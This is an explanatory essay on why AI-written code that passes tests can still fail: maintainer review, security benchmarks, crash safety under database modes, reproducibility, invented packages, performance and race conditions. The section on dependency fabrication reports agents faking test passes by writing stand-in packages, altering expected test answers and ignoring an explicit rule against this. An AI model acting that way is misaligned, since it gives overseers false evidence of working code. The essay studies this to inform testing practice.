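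Stricter tests catch more wrong patches, but each new test may also require one developer's habit and so reject correct patches written differently. Although SWE-ABS had a separate step to prevent this, the tests for 53 tasks still needed repair.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

The maintainers of an open-source project judge a patch by more than its tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared the two standards twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could accept unchanged.

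Most of the faults in those four patches had little to do with correctness. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Only one failed to implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers spent on these tasks.

The later and larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-generated patches without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the same projects had already accepted, and this time approved only 68% of them. METR corrected for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score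 50%.

Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's. The result held for all three projects.

Maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, but not always because the code was incorrect. They could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or being badly written, and they often gave the last reason. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, and the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality. The maintainers also had no automatic checks, and the agents could not revise their work after criticism, as human contributors normally can.

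The study is still useful evidence about hidden assumptions because some of the rejected patches had functional errors that the tests missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches with errors in their main functionality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study. Later models may well write code that maintainers like better, but someone would have to repeat the reviews to find out.

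### Inputs from an attacker

An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that the tests missed. The earlier bound of 3/n does not apply when someone chooses an input to make the program fail. A fault that affects one input in a billion hardly matters in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows that input can make the program fail every time.

*BaxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests this with 392 tasks in which a model writes the part of a web application that runs on the server. It first checks whether the application works and then attacks it. Suppose the task is a calculator that receives a sum as text and returns the result. The shortest solution in Python is to pass the text to "eval", a function that runs any Python expression. This gives the right answer for any sum a tester is likely to try. But it will also run an expression that reads private files, because the code assumes that users only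 send sums.

The best model in the original study, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could successfully attack about half of the working programs. Newer agents write working code much more often.

Their security has not kept pace, at least in figures from Endor Labs, a company that sells security software. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* uses different tasks from BaxBench, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. These are some of its results from spring 2026:

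| Agent program and model | Working code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 18.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% |

At most 28% of the working solutions from Cursor with GPT-5.5 were secure, a figure that assumes all of its secure solutions also worked. Using the same model in Cursor instead of Codex raised the share of working code by 22 percentage points but the share of secure code by less than two points. Cursor helps an agent pass functional tests, but it gives little protection against inputs those tests leave out.

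## Code that is correct only in the environment where it was tested

Code can handle every input correctly during testing and still fail after release because it depended on something in the test environment. In the Rust port of Bun, for example, one step ran in debug builds but not in release builds. When code depends on its environment in this way, a passed test is evidence only that the two work together, and more tests in the same environment cannot show whether the code would work elsewhere.

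*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) separates them for one property, whether a program leaves its data consistent when it crashes. The experiment depends on how databases save changes.

### Transactions and the double refund

A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database saves completely or not at all. Django's *Database transactions* explains that this guarantee holds even if the program crashes. The program opens a transaction, makes its changes and then *commits* them to make them permanent. If it crashes before committing, the database discards them all.

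Python includes a library, sqlite3, for working with SQLite databases. By default, sqlite3 automatically opens a transaction before the program first inserts, updates or deletes data, and keeps it open until the program commits. In *autocommit* mode, the database saves each change immediately unless the program opens a transaction itself. Whoever opens the connection chooses the mode, so a programmer writing a function that receives an existing connection may not know which mode it uses. Both modes are common. Django uses autocommit by default, while psycopg, the usual Python library for PostgreSQL, opens transactions automatically.

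In Mahmud and colleagues' main example, a model writes a function for an online shop that refunds an order of 50. The function adds 50 to the customer's credit, marks the order as refunded and commits. It passes every functional test. But suppose that the server restarts just after the function has added the credit. An operator notices the failed job and runs it again:

| Step | Default mode | Autocommit mode |
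|---|---|---|
| Before the refund | Credit 0, order "paid" | Credit 0, order "paid" |
| The function adds the credit | Change waits in an open transaction | Database saves the change |
| The server restarts | Credit 0, order "paid" | Credit 50, order "paid" |
| The operator runs the job again | Credit 50, order "refunded" | Credit 100, order "refunded" |

In autocommit mode, the customer gets the refund twice, because the order still looks unrefunded when the second run begins. The function assumes, without saying so anywhere, that the connection opens transactions automatically. Explicitly beginning a transaction before the first change would make the function work in both modes.

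### Crashing each program before every write

To find out how common such code is, Mahmud and colleagues wrote 24 short tasks like those developers give a coding assistant, such as transferring money or redeeming a gift card. Nineteen tasks use a database, and eight of those also use something outside it, such as an email or a file. The other five use only files. The requests describe the data and the business rule but do not mention crashes.

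The researchers tested ten models on the tasks. They ran six coding models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, on their own hardware. They used the other four, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5, on someone else's servers through an API. Each model answered each task ten times in up to four wordings, for a total of 9,100 solutions.

The researchers' test harness treats each solution as follows:

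1. It runs the code normally in both modes and checks the result. Code that does not work in the default mode goes no further.
2. It records every point at which the code is about to change something outside itself, for instance by updating the database, writing a file or sending an email.
3. For each of these points, it starts again and crashes the code just before the change. In a loop, it does this at the first, middle and last repetition.
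4. It runs the code once more with the same inputs, as an operator would, and inspects the data.
5. It repeats the crashes and re-runs in the other mode.

This came to 202,401 scenarios. Some solutions built supposedly unique identifiers from the clock, so a re-run looked safe only if it happened within the same second. To keep timing from affecting the results, the harness starts every run at the same simulated time and every re-run ten simulated minutes later.

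Mahmud and colleagues call a solution *unsafe* if some crash leaves its data half-updated in the default mode, for example with money taken from one account but not added to the other. A solution is *safe by accident* if this happens only in autocommit mode, and *safe by design* if it happens in neither mode. For most tasks, they count repeated work, such as a second email, separately.

With the plain requests, none of the 1,092 working database solutions ever left data half-updated in the default mode. In autocommit mode, crashes left data half-updated in 54% of them (95% interval 41% to 66%). The interval is wide because the researchers treated the tasks, not the individual solutions, as the sample. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the local models.

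Claude Sonnet 5 was also the safest model in the default mode, where 7% of its database solutions were unsafe, compared with 31% in autocommit mode. A crash test in the default mode alone would therefore have missed about three-quarters of its unsafe solutions. Both figures are for the same code on the same tasks, so the difference cannot come from the model or the request.

The mode hardly matters for actions outside the database, such as sending an email, because a transaction cannot undo them. Of the working solutions that involved something outside the database, 60% were unsafe even in the default mode. Solutions to the email tasks could simply have given each message an identifying key, since the request specified that the email service ignores any message whose key it has already seen, but many did not.

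### Blocks that look like transactions

A reviewer could in principle find the missing transactions by reading the code. The researchers sorted the working database solutions by how they handle transactions (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding):

| Transaction handling | Share of solutions | Of these, safe by accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 42% |
| A `with conn:` block around the changes | 12% | 73% |
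| Opens its own transaction | 19% | 0% |

The `with conn:` block is the most misleading of these. It commits any open transaction if the code inside it succeeds and rolls it back if an error occurs. But according to Python's documentation, the block "neither implicitly opens a new transaction nor closes the connection". Not opening a transaction makes no difference in the default mode, because sqlite3 opens one at the first change. In autocommit mode there is no transaction to commit or roll back, so the block does nothing.

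The default mode has gaps too, because it opens transactions only for changes to data, not to the database's structure. In a task that required adding a column to a table and filling it in, 98% of the local models' working code was unsafe in the default mode.

### Telling the model, asking for safety and repairing the code

The four wordings of each request differed by a single sentence. The figures here are the shares of working database solutions that were unsafe in autocommit mode:

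| Sentence added to the request | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| The code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
| The connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |
| Data must stay consistent after a crash, and re-running must be safe | 52% | 27% |

Telling a model the connection's mode gives it the fact that a clarifying question might have brought out, but this helps only if the model uses that fact in its code. The API models did, but the local models did not. As a control, Mahmud and colleagues told eight of the models that the connection was in the *default* mode. For the local models, it made almost no difference which mode was named. For Gemma 4 and Flash-Lite, naming autocommit lowered the unsafe share by 32 percentage points more than naming the default mode did.

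Asking for crash safety helped both the API models and the local models. Among database solutions that looked safe in the default mode, the share that was safe only by accident fell from 54% to 24%. The share of solutions that repeated work on the second run fell from 18% to 0.3% for the API models, but only from 33% to 29% for the local models. Slightly less of the local models' code worked when they were asked for crash safety.

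Code can still depend on the database mode for its safety even when the prompt asks directly for crash safety. With that request, only 2% of Gemma 4's working solutions across all 24 tasks were unsafe in the default mode, but 51% of its database solutions were unsafe in autocommit. When the prompt also named the mode, the autocommit figure fell to 2%.

In the repair experiment, the researchers asked all ten models to fix each of 265 unsafe solutions written by the local models. Every request included the requirement and the fact that testing had found a failure. The API models fixed 85% to 98% at the first attempt, depending on the model and the feedback, and 95% to 99% after a second. The local models fixed 1% to 52% at first, and the best of them reached 61%. Between 13% and 34% of the local models' repairs also introduced a kind of failure that the original solution did not have.

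Adding the exact crash that caused the failure raised the success rate by only 3.2 points on average. The strong models evidently could write crash-safe code and mainly needed to be told to do so. This favours testing as a remedy, provided that someone thinks to test for crashes.

The harness's verdicts look reliable. Two people judged 48 of the same cases without seeing its results, and their judgments matched its verdicts on 43. The other five were borderline, such as a leftover file that no record refers to.

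It is less certain how far these rates apply elsewhere. The experiment covered one default of one library, using tasks the researchers wrote rather than tasks from real projects. It included none of the strongest models of December 2026, which may well do better. The models also wrote each solution in a single answer, without tests or tools. A coding agent could test and correct its work, but tests run in the default mode would pass for the same wrong reason.

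### Generated projects on a clean machine

Besides settings such as a database mode, a project depends on *packages*, which are libraries that a tool called a package manager downloads from a list in the project. If the list omits a package that is already installed on the developer's computer, the project may run there but fail on computers without it.

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave 100 prompts to each of three agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The prompts asked for everything needed to run the project on a clean machine, and the researchers installed only what the agents had listed. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without changes. The rate was 89% for Python, 62% for JavaScript and 44% for Java.

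However, most of the failures had little to do with the environment. Only 10 of the 95 projects that failed lacked a package (about 3% of all 300 projects). Fifty had ordinary bugs, such as variables without a value, and most of these would have failed on any machine. The study reports how many packages a project loads for each one the agent listed, but gives two incompatible sets of figures (1.0 and 9.7 for JavaScript, for example), so neither is usable.

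A larger study by two of the same researchers, Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, added C++ and let the agents correct their mistakes. Each agent attempted 50 tasks in four languages. When a project failed in its clean container, an isolated system with only the basic tools for that language, the researchers copied the error message back to the agent, up to ten times:

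| Agent | Python, first attempt | JavaScript, first attempt | C++, first attempt | C++, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86% | 96% | 36% | 100% |
| Codex | 88% | 88% | 44% | 94% |
| Gemini | 32% | 84% | 80% | 98% |

First-attempt rates like these vary too much between studies to describe an agent in general. In the earlier study, 100% of Gemini's Python projects and 80% of Claude Code's Java projects ran, compared with 32% and 18% here. The agents are unlikely to have become so much worse within a year, so the differences probably come mostly from the tasks, prompts and test machines.

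The C++ failures are better evidence of hidden assumptions, because the researchers recorded their causes. Claude Code failed 32 of its 50 first attempts, and 28 of those failures occurred because the code relied on a system library, such as OpenSSL for encryption, that the container did not have. Many developers' computers already have these libraries. Claude Code fixed all 28 after it received the error messages. Codex made the same kind of mistake in 5 of its 28 failures and Gemini in none of its 10. So agents usually recover when the environment produces a clear error, but the refund function produced none.

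A successful run is also weak evidence that the next version an agent writes will work. Vangala and Malik had Claude Code do every task three times from scratch, and it never listed the same packages all three times. The average overlap between two lists, measured as the number of packages on both divided by the number on at least one, was between 0.07 and 0.14, depending on the language. Anyone who regenerates a program instead of editing it may therefore get different assumptions about the environment, and has to test again.

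### Library versions

A complete list of packages can still be wrong because libraries change between versions. In Transformers, a library for running AI models, a function for uploading a model exists in version 4.36.2 but is missing or works differently in 4.8.0.

In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write code for the library versions specified in a request. Their benchmark, VersiBCB, covers 202 versions of 36 Python libraries in 601 combinations and runs each answer in the exact environment requested. Some tasks require new code, and others require the model to adapt supplied working code to different versions.

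DeepSeek-V3 solved 23.9% of the tasks that asked for new code, compared with 88.4% on an extended version of HumanEval. Wu and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the version requirements, so part of this drop may come from the tasks being harder. The model adapted existing code successfully in 66.2% of cases.

One comparison used 82 tasks involving *deprecated* functions, which still work but which the library's developers advise against using and may later remove. When a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, adapted existing code, 53 of its 82 answers passed the tests, but only 35 of those avoided deprecated functions. The other 18 work now but may break if a library update removes those functions.

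Models' training data also covers libraries only up to a certain date. In a preliminary analysis by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 failed about 40% more often on versions released after its training. Giving the small model documentation for the right versions raised its score on writing new code only from 14.6% to 15.2%, or two more tasks out of 335. In one case, the extra material apparently led it to calculate the same statistic twice instead of two different ones.

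All the models in this study are old by the standards of December 2026. They also had to write the benchmark code in one step, whereas a current agent can check which versions are installed and run its code against them. The scores therefore probably understate how well agents do with access to the real environment, but they still matter when an agent works on one machine and the code runs on another.

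### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes name packages that nobody has published. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) had five leading models of 2026 write 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked every package they named against the public registries, PyPI and npm. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the outputs contained at least one.

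Installing a package that doesn't exist normally fails, and the developer notices. But anyone can register an unused name and upload malicious code under it, so a test that correctly fails now could later pass with the attacker's code installed. All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker can predict some of them. Churilov found that at least 23 of the suggested names had previously been used for malware, and somebody registered another with malware after the experiment.

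Checking that a package exists is not enough protection. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models invented were already on PyPI, either as low-quality packages occupying the name or as lookalikes of real packages.

An agent may also create the missing package itself. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) studied agents that set up existing projects so that their tests run. Matter built projects that need a package the agents cannot get, for example because it is on a company's private server. The tests can pass only if the agent writes a stand-in or alters the tests, so the honest response is to report that the setup is impossible.

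SetupX, one of the agents, made the tests pass in all 16 runs where its prompt had no rule against stand-ins, and in 15 of the 24 runs where it did. In one run it quoted the rule, acknowledged that it should report failure, and then wrote the package anyway, calling this "providing the missing dependency". In a modified real project, it invented a secret key and changed the expected answer in a test to match.

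Matter then built a simpler agent to compare remedies, with two unobtainable packages and 16 runs per condition:

| Remedy | Qwen3.5-Plus, runs with a fake pass | GPT-5.6 Luna, runs with a fake pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and a policy that also bans stand-ins | 2 | 0 |
| The tool and a ban in the prompt, with the run ending once the agent reports a problem | 0 | 0 |

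In every run, both models also set up a project whose packages were available, so the remedies did not simply make them give up. But by the earlier formula (1 − p)^n, zero fakes in only 16 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, even if the two projects were typical.

The remedy did not transfer easily either. When it was added to the prompt of Repo2Run, an existing setup agent, all 16 runs still had fake passes. It worked only after Matter changed how the agent issues commands, replaced the prompt with one that put less weight on passing tests, and removed a test reminder shown after every step. An agent under pressure to produce a pass may adapt the environment to the tests, and the pass is then not evidence about the real package.

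### Choosing a second environment

Running the same tests under a second configuration takes little effort, but it helps only if the right conditions change. The solutions that were safe by accident all still worked in autocommit mode, so they would have passed ordinary tests in both modes. They would also have passed crash tests run only in the default mode, because the double refund appears only when a crash occurs in autocommit mode.

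The choice of combinations therefore matters. With ten conditions that can each take two values, changing one at a time requires 11 runs, including the original, and would miss the double refund. Adding every pair of changes brings the total to 56, and trying every combination takes 1,024. Even those 1,024 runs vary only the conditions that someone thought to include.

Code that passes in two environments can still fail in a third. Python's documentation now recommends a mode in which a transaction is always open. SQLite does not allow a program to begin one transaction inside another, so a function that always begins its own would pass in both of Mahmud and colleagues' modes but stop with an error in this one. The function should begin a transaction only if none is open.

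Code that fails in the second environment is not always wrong. The shop's refund function works as long as the shop always connects in the default mode. The shop can record that condition as a precondition and check it when the program starts, or change the function so that it works in any mode.

The result also depends on how the second environment is built. Matter's final check ran the tests in a fresh container that included everything the agent had left behind, even the stand-in package, so the tests passed again. Matter kept these files deliberately, to count fake passes. A team that wants to catch fake passes has to install the packages from their real sources, and even that may not be enough if the stand-in is part of the project's own files.

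Some test environments differ from live use by design. Django's standard test class keeps tests fast and isolated by wrapping each one in a transaction and rolling it back afterwards. Nothing commits, so code that should run after a commit, such as sending a booking confirmation, does not run unless the test triggers it. Django also offers a slower test class that does commit, but it empties the database between tests, so passing there is little evidence of how the code handles millions of records or many users at once.

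## Code that passes on small tests and fails at scale

A search through three test bookings finishes instantly even if the code is inefficient. Its speed on a million bookings depends on how fast the running time grows with the amount of data, and a single small test gives almost no information about that.

### How running time grows

Suppose a clinic's program has to find one patient. Reading the list from the start takes up to one step per patient. If the list is sorted, a binary search halves what remains at each step. A third task, looking for duplicate records, could compare every patient with every patient. The table shows roughly how many steps each takes:

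| Patients | Binary search | Reading the whole list | Comparing all with all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

At a hundred million steps a second, every entry in the first row finishes within a millionth of a second, while the last entry in the bottom row takes nearly three hours. Computer scientists write these three kinds of growth as O(log n), O(n) and O(n²), where n is the number of items. The notation leaves out constant factors. A program that is twice as slow at every size is usually tolerable, but the wrong kind of growth causes a slowdown that increases with the amount of data.

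### A database that read every row

SQLite is a small database that runs inside other programs. In March 2026, a post on the KatanaQuant blog examined an AI-written Rust version of it. The rewrite passed its tests, but it took 1,815 milliseconds to look up 100 rows, one at a time, in a 100-row table. This was 20,171 times as long as the original, which took 0.09 milliseconds.

SQLite gives each row a number and normally stores the table as a tree sorted by that number, so it can find a row in a few steps, much as a binary search does. The table's creator can declare a column, often called "id", as the integer primary key, and SQLite then treats that column as another name for the row number. To find the row with id 57, SQLite checks whether "id" is such a column and, if it is, searches the tree by row number.

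The rewrite had a tree too, but the part that decides how to run a query lacked this check. It treated "id" as an ordinary column, read every row in the table and compared each id with 57. The answer was still right, so a test that checked only the answer would pass.

The blog post attributes the slow lookups to the missing check, but the numbers support only part of that explanation. Finding one row among 100 in a sorted tree takes about seven steps, so 100 lookups take about 700. Reading the whole table for each lookup takes 10,000 comparisons in total, or about 14 times as many. The post also reports a general slowdown of 298 times. Together, these two factors would make the lookups about 4,300 times slower, for a total of about 385 milliseconds. The measured time was about 1,815 milliseconds, so some other overhead must account for the remaining 1,430.

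Repeating the 100 lookups on a table of 1,000 rows would help settle this. If the unexplained part is a fixed overhead per query, it should stay at 1,430 milliseconds while the rest grows tenfold to 3,850 milliseconds, so the total should roughly triple. If reading rows takes nearly all the time, the total should rise about tenfold.

The missing check matters far more in a large table. With a million rows, each lookup needs about a million comparisons instead of 20, or 50,000 times as many, before any other overhead. Users wait longer as the table grows, but there is no definite threshold like the lower limit on file names in the Bun port.

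A test could have caught the missing check without a large table. SQLite can show whether a query will search a table's tree or scan every row, and a test can check this with only three rows. A test could also count the rows read. But to write either test, someone has to consider speed a requirement of the database.

### Stress tests for translated programs

Small tests hide the same kind of problem in code that models translate between programming languages. *TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard collection of translation exercises whose tests check only whether the answers are right, and adds *stress tests*, inputs that demand a lot of time or memory.

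A typical model cannot write out such inputs directly, because a list of a million numbers is more text than it can handle at once. This may be one reason model-written tests tend to be small. Gong and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write short programs that generate the inputs. They kept an input only if correct solutions in C++, Java and Python all ran on it and gave the same output. They then ranked the inputs by how much time and memory the solutions used, showed GPT-4o the generators that had produced the most demanding ones, and asked for more, for up to five rounds.

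One example calculates the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The original program repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger and halves the result while it is even. A translation by the model CodeLlama moved the halving out of the loop, so it happened only at the start. In the original small tests, this version and a good translation both took 0.02 seconds. For 2,147,483,647 and 2,147,483,629, the good translation still took 0.02 seconds, but CodeLlama's took 11.20 seconds.

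The two numbers differ by only 18, so after one subtraction, the version without halving has to subtract 18 from the other number about 119 million times. With halving, the whole calculation takes 17 subtractions. Testing with large numbers alone would not have exposed the problem, because even the version without halving needs only one or two subtractions for two billion and one billion.

Across 1,000 tasks and 28 models, 23.5% of the correct translations took more than twice as much time or memory as the best translation any model had produced for the same task. An expert might have written a better one. Gong and colleagues kept only tasks on which translations differed noticeably, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary code.

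They examined 327 of the inefficient translations by hand:

| Cause | Share | Median slowdown | Average slowdown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worse algorithm or a missed built-in shortcut | 11.9% | 3.2 times | 371.6 times | Reversing a text by adding one letter at a time to the front |
| A less suitable data structure or function | 66.4% | 2.1 times | 6.6 times | A sorted table where an unsorted one is faster |
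| Heavier use of memory | 21.7% | 1.1 times | 2.6 times | Integers of unlimited size where ordinary ones would do |

The gap between the median and the average in the first row means that a few translations were extremely slow while most were only somewhat slow. Only 11 of the 327 used an algorithm that scales worse with input size than the original. Most of these inefficiencies would therefore waste a company's money or keep people waiting, but a few could stop a program from working at all.

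The original tests were clearly too small to tell these groups apart. They took 0.09 seconds on average, and the stress tests took only 0.80 seconds, so running time is a poor reason to leave out larger tests.

In the study, writing correct code and writing fast code were largely separate skills, and this may still be true although the models tested are now old. Claude 4 with extended reasoning translated the most tasks correctly (95.5%) but scored 49.6 out of 100 for speed, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a much smaller model, scored 54.8.

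### Speed benchmarks that cannot measure speed

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked four of the benchmarks built to measure how fast generated code runs: EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Every task in these benchmarks comes with an ordinary solution and another that is supposed to be faster. If the tests cannot show a difference in speed between those two, they can hardly show one between different models' code.

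Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times on each of 1,538 tasks, because running times vary. The supposedly faster solution was measurably faster in only 94 tasks (6.1%). The share was highest on EvalPerf, which was designed to use demanding inputs, at 13.6%.

They then read 308 of the remaining pairs. In 99 of these, the "faster" solution contained no real improvement, and 15 of the 99 pairs were identical programs. The other 209 did contain a real improvement, but the tests did not reveal it.

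In one such task, a program must check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, while the faster one only goes through the pairs. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, which form 20 groups of three and 15 pairs. A list of 1,000 numbers forms about 166 million groups of three but only about 500,000 pairs. In another task, the program must find the longest stretch of text without a repeated letter, and the longest test input has ten characters.

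Le and colleagues had two models write larger tests, including texts of a million characters. One model's tests revealed a difference for 94 of the 209 real improvements and the other's for 102, less than half in each case. Some of the new tests failed for reasons unrelated to size. In one task, the model tested a helper function that the faster solution did not have.

Weak tests can hide the strengths of code as well as its flaws. On the original tests, code by Claude Sonnet 4.5 was measurably faster than the ordinary solution in 150 of the 1,538 tasks. On two sets of larger tests, each written by a different model, it was measurably faster in 680 and 698 tasks.

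### Whether stronger models write faster code

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies and reports new experiments in which thirteen current models wrote code without special instructions about quality. The models' correctness on programming contests held after 1 July 2026 correlated strongly with their scores on one security test (0.95), but only weakly with the speed of their code on EvalPerf (0.22) and Mercury (0.15).

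Kadam concludes that stronger models write cleaner and safer code by default, but not faster code. That may be true, but with only thirteen models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Le and colleagues also found that EvalPerf and Mercury, among other benchmarks, could not separate most fast solutions from ordinary ones, so stronger models could write faster code without scoring higher on them.

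Running time is also hard to measure reliably. Kadam cites a study in which it varied by 12% between identical runs, while the number of instructions the processor carried out varied by only 0.03%. Kadam also tested 22 published techniques for making generated code more efficient, all on the same model. All 22 produced code that ran faster on EffiBench, which measures time, but only nine improved the score on EvalPerf, which counts instructions.

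In tests on the complete code of real projects, by contrast, speed did rise with ability. *PerfAgent* (2026) explains that benchmarks such as GSO and SWE-fficiency give an agent a project and a script that uses it. The agent has to make the script run faster without breaking anything, and the benchmark compares the result with a human expert's optimization. Kadam found that scores on GSO and SWE-fficiency had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98, respectively, with scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks.

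These results are consistent if strong models are good at speeding up code once they know it is too slow. In GSO and SWE-fficiency, someone has already noticed the problem, chosen a workload that shows it and asked for a solution. The SQLite rewrite failed at the earlier stage of noticing the problem, because nothing in its tests suggested that the lookups were slow.

The repository benchmarks have measurement problems of their own. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) is an audit of whether the experts' patches still give the promised speed-up when someone runs them again. Kadam gives figures from such a check by Chen and colleagues, who used four types of machine:

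| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert patch met the benchmark's own rules every time |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 (83%) |
| GSO | 102 | 39 (38%) |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 (8%) |

SWE-Perf, the least reliable of the three, measures speed by timing a project's unit tests. Those tests are designed to check answers, usually on small inputs, so its low reliability agrees with what Le and colleagues found for short exercises. Most of the tests in SWE-fficiency are demanding enough to distinguish fast code from slow code.

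*FormulaCode* (2026) uses performance tests that the projects' own communities maintain. It has 957 tasks from 70 repositories, with about 265 workloads per task. Using many workloads guards against another hidden assumption, that a single timed script is typical. A change that speeds up one use of a library can slow down another, and a benchmark with only one script would record only the gain.

### Two requests at the same time

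Scale also means more people using a program at once, and then the answers themselves can be wrong. Suppose a charity's website adds each donation to a stored balance. The code reads the balance, adds the donation and writes the new total. The balance is 100 when donations of 20 and 30 arrive together:

| Step | First request | Second request | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100 | | 100 |
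| 2 | | Reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Writes 120 | | 120 |
| 4 | | Writes 130 | 130 |

The balance should be 150, but the second request has overwritten the first donation. Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on the order in which the requests read and write the balance. The two reads and two writes can happen in six orders. The balance is right only in the two orders where one request finishes before the other starts.

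An ordinary test sends one request and waits for it to finish before sending the next, so it exercises only the orderings that don't cause the error. The crash tests in the previous section would also miss the error if they ran one copy of the program at a time.

How often donations collide depends on traffic. If 5 milliseconds pass between reading and writing, and donations arrive at random, the average number of collisions per second is 0.005 times the square of the number of donations per second. That is one collision in about eight days at one donation a minute, one every 200 seconds at one a second, and one every two seconds at ten a second. A fault that nobody saw during a trial can therefore become frequent after a successful launch.

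The usual fix is to have the database add the donation to the current stored balance in a single step. Putting the read and the write in a transaction may not be enough, because many databases by default let two transactions read the same row before either changes it.

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on writing Java programs with several *threads*, parts that run at the same time. The 115 tasks were based on 43 problems from a textbook. Running a program a few times can miss bugs that appear only when the threads' steps happen in a certain order, so the researchers used a *model checker*, a tool that systematically goes through the possible orders up to a set limit.

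GPT-5 did best, with 77.4% of its programs correct at the first attempt, compared with 67.8% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 66.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some failures did not involve timing, because the program did not compile or stopped with an ordinary error. The checker reported between 8 and 12 race conditions or *deadlocks* for each of these three models. In a deadlock, two threads each wait for the other to release something, so neither continues. A program can have several errors, so at most 7% to 10% of each model's programs had a race condition or deadlock.

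These figures probably miss some errors. The researchers read 115 programs that the checker had passed and found nine wrong, for instance because threads passed on the wrong values. Newer models may do much better. But every request stated that several threads would run at once, which made the tasks easier than they would be in practice. Someone who asks for a donation page is unlikely to mention that. Huang and colleagues also left out tasks that use a database, where errors like the lost donation occur.

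*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes both kinds of error in a tool for finding and repairing security flaws. The developers had generated more than 90% of the tool's code with help from language models. During a trial round, a deadlock froze one of its services after a few hours. In another part of the system, several processes wrote their results to a file with the same name, so the system sometimes submitted the wrong file. The developers do not attribute either fault to AI, and people have made both mistakes for decades. However, the developers found debugging harder because they knew the generated code less well than code they had written themselves.

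### The objection that early optimization is wasteful

Programmers have long had a reason not to worry about speed at first. In 1974, Donald Knuth called premature optimization "the root of all evil" because programmers spent so much effort speeding up code where speed did not matter. A clinic's software can read a list of 300 patients in full for every search without a noticeable delay. A faster version is often longer, harder to check and more likely to contain a mistake. The median slowdown was about twofold in most of the *TRACE* cases, which suggests that much inefficient code is good enough.

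This is a sound argument against making everything fast, but it depends on knowing that the data will stay small. The clinic's program is fine for 300 patients but may be useless to a national health service, even though both could make the same request, "find a patient by name". Anyone who decides that speed does not matter is therefore assuming a limit on size. Writing that limit down as a precondition, such as "up to 10,000 patients and 20 requests at once", answers the objection. The simple version can then stay for as long as the condition holds.

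A general request for fast code is a weak substitute for stating the input size. When Gong and colleagues told models to be efficient, GPT-4o's speed score rose from 48.8 to 50.5 and Claude 4's fell from 48.8 to 47.9. Kadam gave four models instructions to write good code, with efficiency named among other qualities. No model's code became measurably more efficient, and one model's became less efficient. Stating the size is more useful because it also gives the tester a specific size to test.

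A simple test is to run the program at the stated size, then at twice that size, and compare the times. If the time roughly doubles, it is growing in proportion to the amount of data, and if it quadruples, it is growing with the square of that amount. Times usually vary by 12% between runs, which is too little to confuse the two results. A program that takes one second for 10,000 patients and four seconds for 20,000 would need nearly three hours for a million, so it is worth deciding now whether the program will ever have to handle that many. The test can still miss slowness that depends on particular values, as in the divisor example.

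Knuth's warning about premature optimization does not excuse every slow program, because in the same passage he advised programmers not to pass up improvements in the critical 3% of the code. In almost any database, finding a row by its primary key is part of that 3%. The warning also does not apply to the lost donation, because losing money when two people donate at once is a correctness error.

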